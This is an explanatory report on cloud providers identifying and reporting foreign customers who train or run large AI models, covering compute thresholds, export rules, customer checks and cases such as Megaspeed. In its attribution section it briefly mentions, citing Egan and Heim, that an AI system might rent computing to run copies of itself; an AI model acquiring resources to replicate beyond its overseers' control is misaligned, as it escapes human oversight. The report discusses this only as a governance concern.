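# Reporting by Cloud Providers on Foreign Organisations' Large AI Models

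## What does it mean for a cloud provider to report a foreign organisation's AI model?

Organisations that build or run large AI models often rent computing power over a network from companies called cloud providers. In the basic form of this service, which US rules call "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), the customer rents machines and supplies its own software. The machines can be in a different country from the customer, so an organisation that cannot buy advanced AI chips at home may still be able to use chips located abroad. Some governments therefore want cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to tell officials when one of them trains or runs a large AI model.

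Suppose that a company headquartered in China wants to train such a model. Its subsidiary in Singapore rents 4,000 advanced chips for 90 days in a Malaysian data centre, whose owner bought them from a US supplier. A cloud provider operates the machines, but the subsidiary deals with a reseller, which buys computing time in bulk and sells it on. Engineers in China log in, upload their code and data, and later download the finished model without any chip entering China. The case is invented, but each party has a real counterpart in the industry, and each knows something different.

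| Party | Part in the example | What it ordinarily knows |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs the chips and sells them, here through the US supplier | How many chips it sold and to whom; little about later users |
| Data centre owner | Owns the building and the chips | Its tenant, the cloud provider, and how much power the machines draw |
| Cloud provider | Operates the machines and sells time on them | Which account used which chips and for how long |
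| Reseller | Signs the contract with the customer | The name on the contract and who pays the bill |
| Customer | The Singapore subsidiary, which rents the chips | The model, the data and the purpose |
| Ultimate parent | The Chinese company at the top of the chain of ownership | All that the customer knows, and what it plans to do with the model |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud providers could do for regulators, found that providers already collect billing data and technical measurements of how customers use the hardware. They generally cannot inspect a customer's code or training data. So in the example, only the customer and its parent have all the facts. To report that a named Chinese company trained a model of a certain size, someone has to match the reseller's contract with the cloud provider's usage logs and then trace the subsidiary's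 ownership back to China.

### Training, inference and the amount of computing

Training builds a model from data. The computer makes a prediction, measures the error, slightly adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model (its parameters), and repeats this a very large number of times. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, also counts as training but usually takes far less computing.

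Both activities need many chips, for somewhat different reasons. The job in the example takes 4,000 chips 90 days and would take a single chip almost a thousand years. Developers therefore divide the work among chips, which must constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the chips had to be in the same place. Fast links between sites have since loosened that constraint, and the US remote access rule of November 2026 counts linked data centres together.

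Inference on a large model needs linked chips because the model does not fit in one chip's memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. The H100, a widely used data centre chip from the US company Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 13 of them. A busy service runs many copies at once, but the copies do not need to communicate with each other, so the operator can spread them over several buildings or cloud providers more easily than a training run.

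The usual measure of a training run is its training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into it:

training computation = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

The same formula appears in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), where the cloud provider works it out for each customer from its allocation logs and usage data, and then checks the total against the chip-hours it has billed. The third term is there because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the customer achieves 34% of that peak, a rate that Heim and colleagues assume, the example comes to

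4,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 10^25 operations.

That is a tenth of the 10^26 operations that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set as its reporting threshold. To reach 10^26 in the same 90 days, the customer would need about 38,000 H100s. Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000, which implies a chip with a peak speed of only about 630 trillion operations per second. Anyone converting a threshold into a number of chips should therefore check which peak speed the estimate assumes.

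The provider can most easily calculate the total number of operations a customer has run, but the customer may have divided that total among several models. The 10^25 operations in the example could have gone into one large model or a dozen small ones. Heim and colleagues therefore treat a customer's total as an upper limit on the size of any single job.

US export rules mostly measure chips rather than training runs. They use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length prevents a seller from making a chip look weaker by quoting its speed on longer numbers, since chips can usually perform more operations per second on shorter ones. The H100, for example, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers,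 but 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both give a TPP of about 15,800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced TPP in October 2023. Exporters had complained that the previous measure relied on a count of "operations" that the rules did not define, and BIS agreed in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the calculation was ambiguous. A chip falls under the strictest entry for data centre chips if its TPP is 4,800 or more, according to *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, a note by the law firm Fenwick. Some less powerful chips also qualify if their performance is high enough relative to their area. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

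Under the rules, an installation's aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of its chips. The 4,000 H100s in the example have an aggregate TPP of about 63 million, roughly five times the threshold for the remote access rule.

Aggregate TPP is the capacity that a customer has at a given moment, while training computation is the work done over a period. Aggregate TPP is the same whether the customer keeps the chips for an hour or a year. An official can therefore apply a TPP limit on the day the contract begins, whereas a training run crosses a computation threshold only after weeks or months. An official also cannot tell from aggregate TPP whether the chips are training a model or running one.

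### Export controls and countries of concern

An export control is a legal restriction on sending particular goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The sender needs a licence, which the government can refuse or attach conditions to. BIS writes and enforces the US export rules for advanced chips and decides on licence applications. The rules also cover re-export from one foreign country to another and transfer between two parties within the same foreign country. Whether a licence is needed can depend on the item, the destination, the recipient or what the recipient will do with the item. A rule based on what the recipient will do with the item is called an end-use control, and it applies wherever the item is going.

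The countries of concern for rented computing are those in Country Group D:5 of the US export rules, plus Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide to the remote access rule, describes the group as the countries under a US arms embargo. They include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to BIS's *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule*, US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China but Macau as a separate destination, so Macau has to be named on its own. Malaysia is not a country of concern, but advanced chips bound for it have needed a licence since November 2026, with an exception for US-headquartered companies, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high.

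### Checking, recording, reporting and refusing

People often say "reporting" when they mean a group of duties that a law can impose one at a time.

A customer check requires the provider to verify who the customer is and who owns it. The practice comes from banking, where it is called "know your customer" (KYC). In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the check covers the customer's identity, its beneficial owners (the people or companies that ultimately own or control it), its key personnel and its stated purpose. The depth of the check matters because the reseller in the example would find only an unremarkable Singapore company if it looked no further than the registration certificate. It has to trace the shareholdings to find the parent in China.

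Record keeping obliges the provider to retain information such as contracts, chip-hours and payment details, but not to send it to anyone. Heim and colleagues expect that in many cases the provider would keep the records in-house and release them only in response to a legal demand such as a warrant. The records mainly help investigators find out, after a dangerous model comes to light, who rented the chips and when.

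A reporting duty requires the provider to send information to a government when a specified event occurs, without waiting for a request. The US proposed a duty of this type in 2024, triggered by a foreign customer training a large model. A report does not by itself stop the activity, so the training run in the example could continue for its full 90 days even after US officials had been told about it.

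Unlike reporting, licensing and refusal can stop an activity. Someone must get permission before it begins, and without that permission the customer gets nothing. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the remote access rule, applies this approach to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from countries of concern. The obligation falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, which may not be the firm that manages the customer's account.

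A cloud provider can also refuse service after a customer has started using it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a government cannot recall a chip after its export or control what the buyer does with it, while a cloud provider can cut off a remote user at any time. They therefore regard renting out computing power as easier to control than selling chips, provided that the provider knows who its customers are. Under their proposed scheme, providers would verify customers, keep records, report customers that match a government's description of high risk, and deny service to entities of concern.

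A government can require customer checks and reporting separately. A provider may therefore know exactly who its customer is and have no duty to tell anyone, or it may report a large training run under the name of a shell company because no rule required it to find out who controlled the company. Governments can also make customer checks a condition of a licence. When BIS set terms for certain chip sales to China in January 2026, in a rule in the Federal Register (2026), it required the recipient to run "rigorous" KYC procedures so that unauthorised parties could not use the chips remotely.

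### Which organisations count as foreign

Each of these duties needs a definition of the customers it applies to, and "foreign-operated" can refer to at least four things: the nationality of the people involved, where they work from, where the company is headquartered, or who owns it. For example, the Singapore subsidiary is Chinese if classified by its ultimate parent, but if classified by its place of business, it is a company from Singapore, which is not a country of concern.

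US export controls on advanced chips identify restricted companies by where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) records that BIS requires a licence to supply such chips to these companies anywhere outside the United States. The remote access rule applies the same test to customers who rent the chips. A subsidiary that moves from Shanghai to Singapore is therefore still covered if its parent does not move.

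Other definitions of "foreign" would cover different customers. A rule based on nationality would cover a Chinese citizen who works for a Californian company, but a rule based on headquarters would not. An American firm's Beijing office would count as foreign if the rule used the location of its users, but not if it used the location of the parent company. The 2024 proposal applied to foreign customers in general, so it would have covered a French laboratory that rented chips from an American cloud provider, though the remote access rule does not.

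Ownership is the hardest of the four to apply because it comes in degrees. If a Chinese fund holds 30% of the shares in a Singapore start-up, the start-up does not have a Chinese parent in the ordinary sense. But BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in a country of concern, and they must then decide how to treat a minority stake.

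None of these definitions depends on where the model was developed. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download. If a Malaysian hospital runs one of them on rented chips, a rule about Chinese customers does not apply to the hospital, even though the model is Chinese.

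## Why do governments want these reports?

Officials and researchers give four main reasons for wanting to know who rents computing power and how much they use: attribution, warning, enforcement and precision. The reasons rest on different premises, so a government can accept one and reject another.

### Attribution

An attacker abroad can rent a server in the United States under a false name and launch an attack from it. The victim sees traffic from an American address, which looks ordinary. Only the cloud provider can connect that address to a customer, and if it never verified the customer's identity, investigators can't trace the attack any further. Providers should therefore verify identities before an attack happens.

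This reasoning is older than the concern about large AI models. It lay behind President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of 2021, which told the Commerce Department to make US providers of IaaS verify their foreign customers. One cheap server is enough for many attacks, so a duty meant to prevent them has to cover small accounts as well as large ones. Egan and Heim suggest a light check for every customer and a thorough one for those who use enough computing to train a leading model. They also say an AI system might try to rent computing, for instance to run copies of itself, and argue that providers should deal only with legitimate legal entities.

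This reasoning depends on a check exposing a false name, which is doubtful. An attacker may use a stolen identity or break into an honest customer's server, and the provider's records then point to the wrong person.

### Warning

Training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the cloud provider can see that use. If the largest training runs produce the most capable models, a government that learns of such a run gets warning of a new capability before anyone can use it. Executive Order 14110 relied on this argument.

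How much notice the government gets depends on what triggers the report. A job that runs at a steady pace and will total C operations crosses a threshold of T operations after a fraction T/C of its duration. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a 90-day job on 38,000 H100s crosses it on the last day, so the report would arrive when the model was already finished. A 90-day job on twice as many chips would cross it on day 45. A government has to ask for the planned size of the job to get notice earlier.

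Egan and Heim expect providers will usually know the planned size, because customers who want thousands of chips have to negotiate with sales staff in advance. Where the size is uncertain, they suggest the provider set alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold. For the job on 38,000 chips, those alerts would come on days 45 and 72.

Some reports would be false alarms. Developers run many trials before the final training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that all the runs together may use two to four times the computation of the final one. A customer whose account shows 10^26 operations may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25. The report also doesn't show what the model can do. Officials can ask a domestic developer, but a foreign one may not answer. Officials can then only guess at the model's capabilities and prepare for them, or try to stop the run.

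### Enforcement

A ban on exporting chips is meant to deny a country computing power, but a company from that country can rent the same computing power from a cloud provider. A government that only counts shipped chips may conclude that its ban is working while the companies it targeted train their models elsewhere. To find out whether this is happening, it needs to know who the cloud providers' users are.

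American legislators made this argument in the January 2026 House debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), where Representative Huizenga said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." BIS (2026) also said in its press release that the remote access rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Before the rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

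In the same debate, Representative Amo said that the controls on China and Russia were known to be working because both countries had tried so hard to get around them. Those attempts show that the chips are wanted, but not how often the attempts succeed. By contrast, a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours stricter controls, describes "clear evidence" that firms in China's military industrial base gained access to large amounts of computing power despite the controls (FDD, 2026). Better records of who uses the chips would help settle this disagreement.

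The enforcement argument depends on the case for the ban, and the US government has been inconsistent about the ban. FDD points out that the Commerce Department also authorised sales of more powerful chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, including one that parts of China's defence industry had requested. It is hard to justify monitoring a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia if the government lets the company buy the same chip and install it in Shanghai.

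### Precision

A government can control access to rented computing power more precisely than it can control exported chips. One Chinese buyer with a few chips is no strategic threat, but Egan and Heim note that buyers inside China could pool their chips into a large installation that US officials cannot see. Customers cannot accumulate rented computing power this way, because they keep no chips when the contract ends. The provider also measures each customer's use separately, so a government that knows who the customers are can restrict one without affecting the rest.

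The chip sales that BIS allowed in January 2026 show how little control a seller keeps once the chips are delivered. The rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the supplier ships to customers in the United States. BIS could set this limit in advance, but after delivery it had to rely on the recipient to check its own customers.

A government could apply the precision argument in stricter or looser ways. Egan and Heim would refuse large amounts of computing only to organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods. Above a set amount of computing, the remote access rule applies to every company headquartered in a country of concern. But BIS reviews the licence applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media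 companies use to choose what to show people.

### The harms that BIS names

In the remote access rule, BIS writes that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence activities. It gives these examples:

- better weapons, both advanced conventional ones and weapons of mass destruction
- spying and sabotage over computer networks
- the theft of algorithms
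- "weaponized disinformation"

BIS says the items on its list "could threaten" national security but cites no incident, estimate or study. It had explained its military concerns more fully in a January 2025 rule in the Federal Register (2025). BIS wrote that China wants advanced computing to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies, and that large models can improve the design of weapons and the speed, accuracy and planning of military decisions. This explains how harm could occur, but not how likely it is or how much rented computing power would add to it. In October 2023 BIS also named high-tech surveillance as a concern alongside weapons, but its 2026 examples do not include surveillance.

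More specific evidence comes from two researchers outside the government, McFaul and Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their April 2026 article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, reports on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, published over three years. Many of the requests are for models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

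| Harm that BIS names | Examples in McFaul and Bresnick |
|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | None |
| Advanced conventional weapons | A request for a DeepSeek-based system to control groups of unmanned vehicles |
| Cyber-espionage and disruption | A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek and offered "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |
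| Algorithmic theft | No procurement request, but they mention reports that Chinese developers trained models on the outputs of US models |
| Disinformation | A request for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems |

These documents are good evidence of what Chinese military units want, but weaker evidence of what they received or how well it worked. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess how widely the PLA uses US chips. Many of the documents require domestic technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk.

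The quantities of computing are also small. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to use with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The chips' aggregate TPP is about 250,000, roughly 2% of the level at which the remote access rule applies, so a report on large customers would not mention a laboratory using so few. The companies used far more computing earlier, when they trained the models. McFaul and Bresnick argue for restrictions at that stage because China's best models come from commercial developers and the PLA adopts them, so slowing commercial development would also hold back the military.

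If they are right, the precision argument is weaker. Refusing service to a military customer achieves little when the military can use a model that a civilian company trained and published. To prevent that, a government would have to restrict the civilian company too, and soon most of the country's leading developers.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

Microsoft called for customer checks on advanced AI computing in May 2023, and Egan and Heim published the first full case for them that October. They proposed a scheme intended to close the gap in the chip controls, give notice of sudden advances, and give the government the experience it would need to regulate AI at all.

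They proposed initially setting the threshold at the amount of computation used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. They cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million, and they reasoned that anyone spending that much could afford the paperwork. Only a handful of models would have qualified in 2023. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers would fall either far below the threshold or well above it. The number above the threshold would grow, because the computation developers used for training was doubling every six to twelve months, and the government would review the threshold regularly with the industry.

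Above the threshold, providers would report customers that matched a high-risk profile. Being on the Entity List, having strong links to a country of concern, or having an unclear source of funds would count towards a match. So would requesting much more computing than the leading models normally needed, whoever the customer was. The last criterion serves the warning argument, while the others mostly serve enforcement.

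Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme has gaps. It does not cover inference or small models. A customer can split a project among several accounts or providers, and antitrust law may limit how much information competing providers can share. Shell companies can hide the real owner. Providers can ask what the computing is for, but often cannot verify the answer, and some sell "confidential" services that make it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim also warn that a scheme in the United States alone could drive customers to countries with looser rules. Some of these gaps are enforcement problems that better records might reduce. The omission of small models and inference is more serious, because it raises the question of whether training computation is a good indicator of danger.

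### Does the amount of computing track danger?

A reporting threshold makes sense if models that took more computation to train tend to be more dangerous. The argument from attribution does not depend on this premise, but the others do, at least when they are used to justify reports on large customers only. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) accepts the premise and calls for an international system that could pause the largest training runs. It describes computation as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. It argues that tests of a finished model can find only the dangers that testers think to look for, whereas a regulator can count operations objectively and before the model exists.

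Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that any fixed threshold would soon be outdated, because better model designs and training methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If, for example, that computation fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could stay just under a threshold of 10^26 operations and still build a model that would have needed about 9 × 10^26 when the government set the threshold.

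Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and gains part of that model's ability without repeating the large training run. The provider sees only the smaller job. A threshold on rented chips cannot address this, so a government that wants to prevent distillation has to control access to the stronger model. The Commerce Department moved in that direction in June 2026. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department treated remote access to certain models as a controlled release, although its published opinions had long suggested that remote access to cloud software was not one.

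Egan and Heim acknowledge that specialised models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons in 2023 without needing massive computation, and they cite work by Urbina and colleagues (2022) on drug-discovery software. They would leave such models to other safeguards, because a reporting threshold low enough to include them would give officials too many reports to handle.

A model can also gain ability after training. It often gets better results if the operator lets it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem, and none of that computation counts towards a training threshold. The remote access rule has an advantage over Egan and Heim's scheme here because it measures the capacity the customer can use, so it applies whether the chips are training a model or running one.

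Defenders of thresholds reply that the largest runs still produce the leading models, because the developer with the most chips can also use more efficient methods to build something better still. This is a good answer for a government that fears falling behind a rival, since it cares about the best model at any given time. It does not help if the government fears a particular capability, such as useful advice on making a pathogen. That capability is just as dangerous when a better model exists, and more people can afford it each year.

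Another reply is that governments can revise the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel, and cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. They also suggest lowering the threshold when a model matches an earlier one's results with less computation. But the two fears require revisions in opposite directions. The threshold has to rise to keep catching only the leading models, but it has to fall to keep catching a fixed capability, which would cover more and more ordinary customers.

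The most convincing reply is that a threshold selects the customers officials should look at and does not judge whether their models are dangerous. Egan and Heim treat the provider's figures as a reason for further checks, much like a bank's report of a large cash deposit, which does not accuse anyone of a crime. An imprecise measure of risk is tolerable if crossing the threshold only leads to a few questions, but less so if the customer loses access or has to wait for a licence.

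### Watching a rival and slowing it down

Under any of these arguments, the government might want to watch a rival's progress or to slow it down. If it wants to watch, it is better off when the rival's developers rent from companies that send reports, because officials learn when the large runs take place and how big they are, and can still have the service cut off later. A government that wants to slow the rival down would prefer that those runs not happen at all.

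US officials have been open about the second aim. BIS writes that its restrictions "will undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Lawyers at Morrison Foerster describe the chip controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier models, for civilian as well as military purposes. That effort goes further than preventing the harms on BIS's list, which are all military, intelligence or criminal.

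Egan and Heim lean towards monitoring foreign cloud customers rather than cutting them off. When they wrote, a bill in Congress would have prohibited anyone in China or Macau from using controlled chips remotely. They opposed a blanket ban because it would drive customers away from American companies and encourage China to concentrate on its own chips or find access elsewhere. As long as Chinese developers use American services, they depend on American software, and the provider knows how much computing each of them uses.

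The two aims conflict once customers learn what happens after a report. If a provider reports the Singapore subsidiary's training run and officials only take note, the parent company in China may dislike the disclosure, but it has its model and may well come back. If officials have the service cut off, the parent has a strong reason to hide its identity behind another company next time, divide the job into smaller pieces, or rent from a provider that reports to nobody. Other Chinese developers will learn to do the same, and later reports will contain less information. But a government that holds back to keep watching lets its own country's chips be used to train a model that the PLA may later adopt.

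Which aim should take priority depends largely on what other computing power the rival can use. If Chinese developers have no comparable source, a refusal sets them back a great deal, and the United States loses little information. That becomes less true as they move to domestic chips. McFaul and Bresnick report that Beijing has issued guidance to limit Chinese AI developers' use of foreign chips, that DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to running more of their inference on domestic ones, and that the developer Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei chips. When a developer trains a model on Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre, Washington receives no report and no American supplier can stop the training.

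## How have foreign organisations used rented chips abroad?

Chinese companies have gained the use of restricted US chips in two ways. Some rent time on chips that stay in another country, such as Malaysia. US export law generally allowed this before November 2026. Others obtain chips smuggled into China without a licence. Press coverage often combines the two, but only renting leaves usage records with a cloud provider abroad.

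### Chinese state bodies on American clouds

In August 2024 Reuters reported on more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases. At least 11 state-linked bodies had sought restricted US technology or cloud services, and four of them named Amazon Web Services (AWS). Shenzhen University, for instance, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which it could not import without a US licence. AWS said it complied with US law.

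The amounts were small. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, $28,000 pays for 7,000 chip-hours, or one server with eight H100s for about five weeks. Running at 34% of peak speed, the server would perform roughly 8.5 × 10^21 operations in that time, less than a ten-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110. The university, like the other buyers that named AWS, bought through a Chinese intermediary, so Amazon's direct customer was a reseller. Reuters learned of the university only because Chinese public bodies publish their tenders.

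### Large contracts in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia

The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times later described much larger contracts, most of them for Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

| Customer | Provider and place | Chips | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese AI company | Data centre in Malaysia | About 300 Nvidia servers | Wall Street Journal, June 2025 |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indosat, a telecoms company, in Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Wall Street Journal, November 2025 |
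| Tencent | Datasection, a small Tokyo-listed company, in Osaka | A large part of about 15,000 Blackwell chips | Financial Times, December 2025 |
| ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Aolani Cloud, in Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwell chips, planned | Wall Street Journal, March 2026 |

The Indonesian case is the clearest example of lawful renting. Indosat bought 32 server racks with 72 chips each for about $100 million, and INF Tech was to use them for models in finance and science. INF Tech told the newspaper that it did no military research and complied with US export rules. The chips' combined TPP is about seven times the threshold of the new remote access rule, so the same contract would now require a licence.

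In Japan, Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, rented chips from Datasection through an intermediary. Datasection had told its investors about a large computing contract in a filing that showed someone had reserved thousands of chips but did not name Tencent.

The unnamed company in Malaysia flew four engineers from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, which held 80 terabytes of training data. Carrying the data by hand avoided a slow internet transfer that might have attracted attention. The company had earlier rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When sellers began to check Singapore buyers more closely, it set up a Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore holding company as the parent. Renting was lawful, but the company expected trouble if its name appeared on the contract.

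ByteDance's plan with Aolani Cloud was part of a wider practice. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. Nvidia responded to the report about Aolani by saying that the export rules deliberately allowed cloud companies to build and operate outside the restricted countries.

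### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore with its main data centres in Malaysia. The accusations against it include both providing remote access to Chinese customers and smuggling, so it does not fit easily under either heading.

Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites earlier reporting that Megaspeed acquired Nvidia chips worth more than $4.8 billion in two years. An October 2025 New York Times investigation had put the total at about $2 billion, and Tom's Hardware adds that Megaspeed had planned to buy another $3.2 billion worth before it stopped in July 2025. The source of the money is unclear. Thairath Online reports that a Bloomberg investigation found the company's imports were worth many thousands of times its cash on hand.

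Megaspeed sent chips to Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely, according to Reuters reporter Cherney's summary of New York Times reporting. If that is all that happened, those customers did much the same as INF Tech. But US prosecutors allege that servers went to China itself. If both accounts are true, they concern different servers or the same servers at different times.

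Prosecutors made their allegations in an indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, arranged shipments of Nvidia chips to China and used his companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Some of Megaspeed's customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. In one order described in Farrell's *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (2026), Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the US server maker Super Micro, allegedly told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed.

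That order accounts for only part of what Megaspeed bought. If each server held eight chips and each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server's cost, 1,000 servers would be worth $400 million, less than a tenth of $4.8 billion. The indictment's larger figure of $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers in the alleged scheme, which also had other customers. Nobody has shown publicly what happened to most of Megaspeed's chips.

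#### What has been proved

No court has found that Megaspeed broke the law, and the company is not a defendant. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial. Shao and a third defendant are fugitives. Farrell reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a broker charged in the original case, signed a plea agreement in September.

The US government has also acted against the company without going to court. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. The legal standard for a listing is much lower than for a conviction. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any diversion had occurred. One of the other six companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, which press reports identify as a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said Apex had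 never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to defend itself.

Singapore has looked for breaches of its own law, since it does not enforce other countries' export controls. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), explains that the police suspect false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and want to know whether the servers then went somewhere else. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence against Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, over the declarations. They gave her a warning for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role, and barred her from returning to Singapore. Their investigation of the company and six other people continues.

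Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. It has hired a US law firm to inventory all its chips. A complete inventory would help settle whether the chips are in Southeast Asia or China, but it would not show who had been using them.

#### How investigators found the company

Megaspeed became widely known in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive resigned after reports of a relationship with Huang. The US investigation had begun in 2024, when the Commerce Department's monitoring for diverted chips picked up suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June.

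Singapore's police had begun their own investigation in February 2025. The minister in charge told reporters that the country's wider inquiry into server sales had started with a tip-off, which Fortune (2025) describes as anonymous. Singapore did not know that the United States was also looking into Megaspeed until 24 June 2025, when US officials came to check on the company's chips. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the police later asked the United States repeatedly for help in getting information from Super Micro and received little.

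US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware. They could spot this warning sign without knowing who Megaspeed's customers were. Chips use so much electricity that a building's power supply limits how many it can run. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. If a buyer's known buildings can supply only 50 megawatts, they have room for about 36,000. The other 64,000 may be in a warehouse, an undisclosed building, or China.

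Ownership records were less useful. After the New York Times report, Nvidia said that its checks had found no diversion, that a company based outside China owned all of Megaspeed, and that Megaspeed had no shareholders in China. According to the US government's timeline, Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed by then. For *THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY*, Cheong and Lim (2025), two reporters from Singapore's Straits Times, looked for the Singaporean businessman behind Megaspeed but could not find him. The address of his own company led them to a co-working space, where the receptionist had no record of the company.

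Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Department that Megaspeed was a spin-off of 7Road, which he called a Chinese government-owned cloud company (Cotton 2025). The Entity List now gives "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed. Megaspeed was spending thousands of times more than it had, so its unclear source of funds, which is one of Egan and Heim's signs of high risk, would have been easier to notice than its ownership.

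### How much computing is involved?

Megaspeed's purchases are large enough to affect any national total, but the published estimates cover only smuggling. Quartz reports an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand Nvidia chips into China in 2024. For 2025, Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes a Financial Times investigation of sales contracts and company documents. The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

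| Estimate | Period | Unit | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | Dollars | $1 billion |
| Epoch AI, documented cases | To the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Nearly 300,000 |
| Epoch AI, likely total | To the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million; median 660,000 |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. CNAS counts chips in a single year. Epoch AI adds up several years and converts every chip into H100s of equal computing power, so a newer chip counts as more than one. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. At $50,000 per chip, the Financial Times figure of $1 billion would buy 20,000 chips, equal to about 46,000 H100s if they were all B200s.

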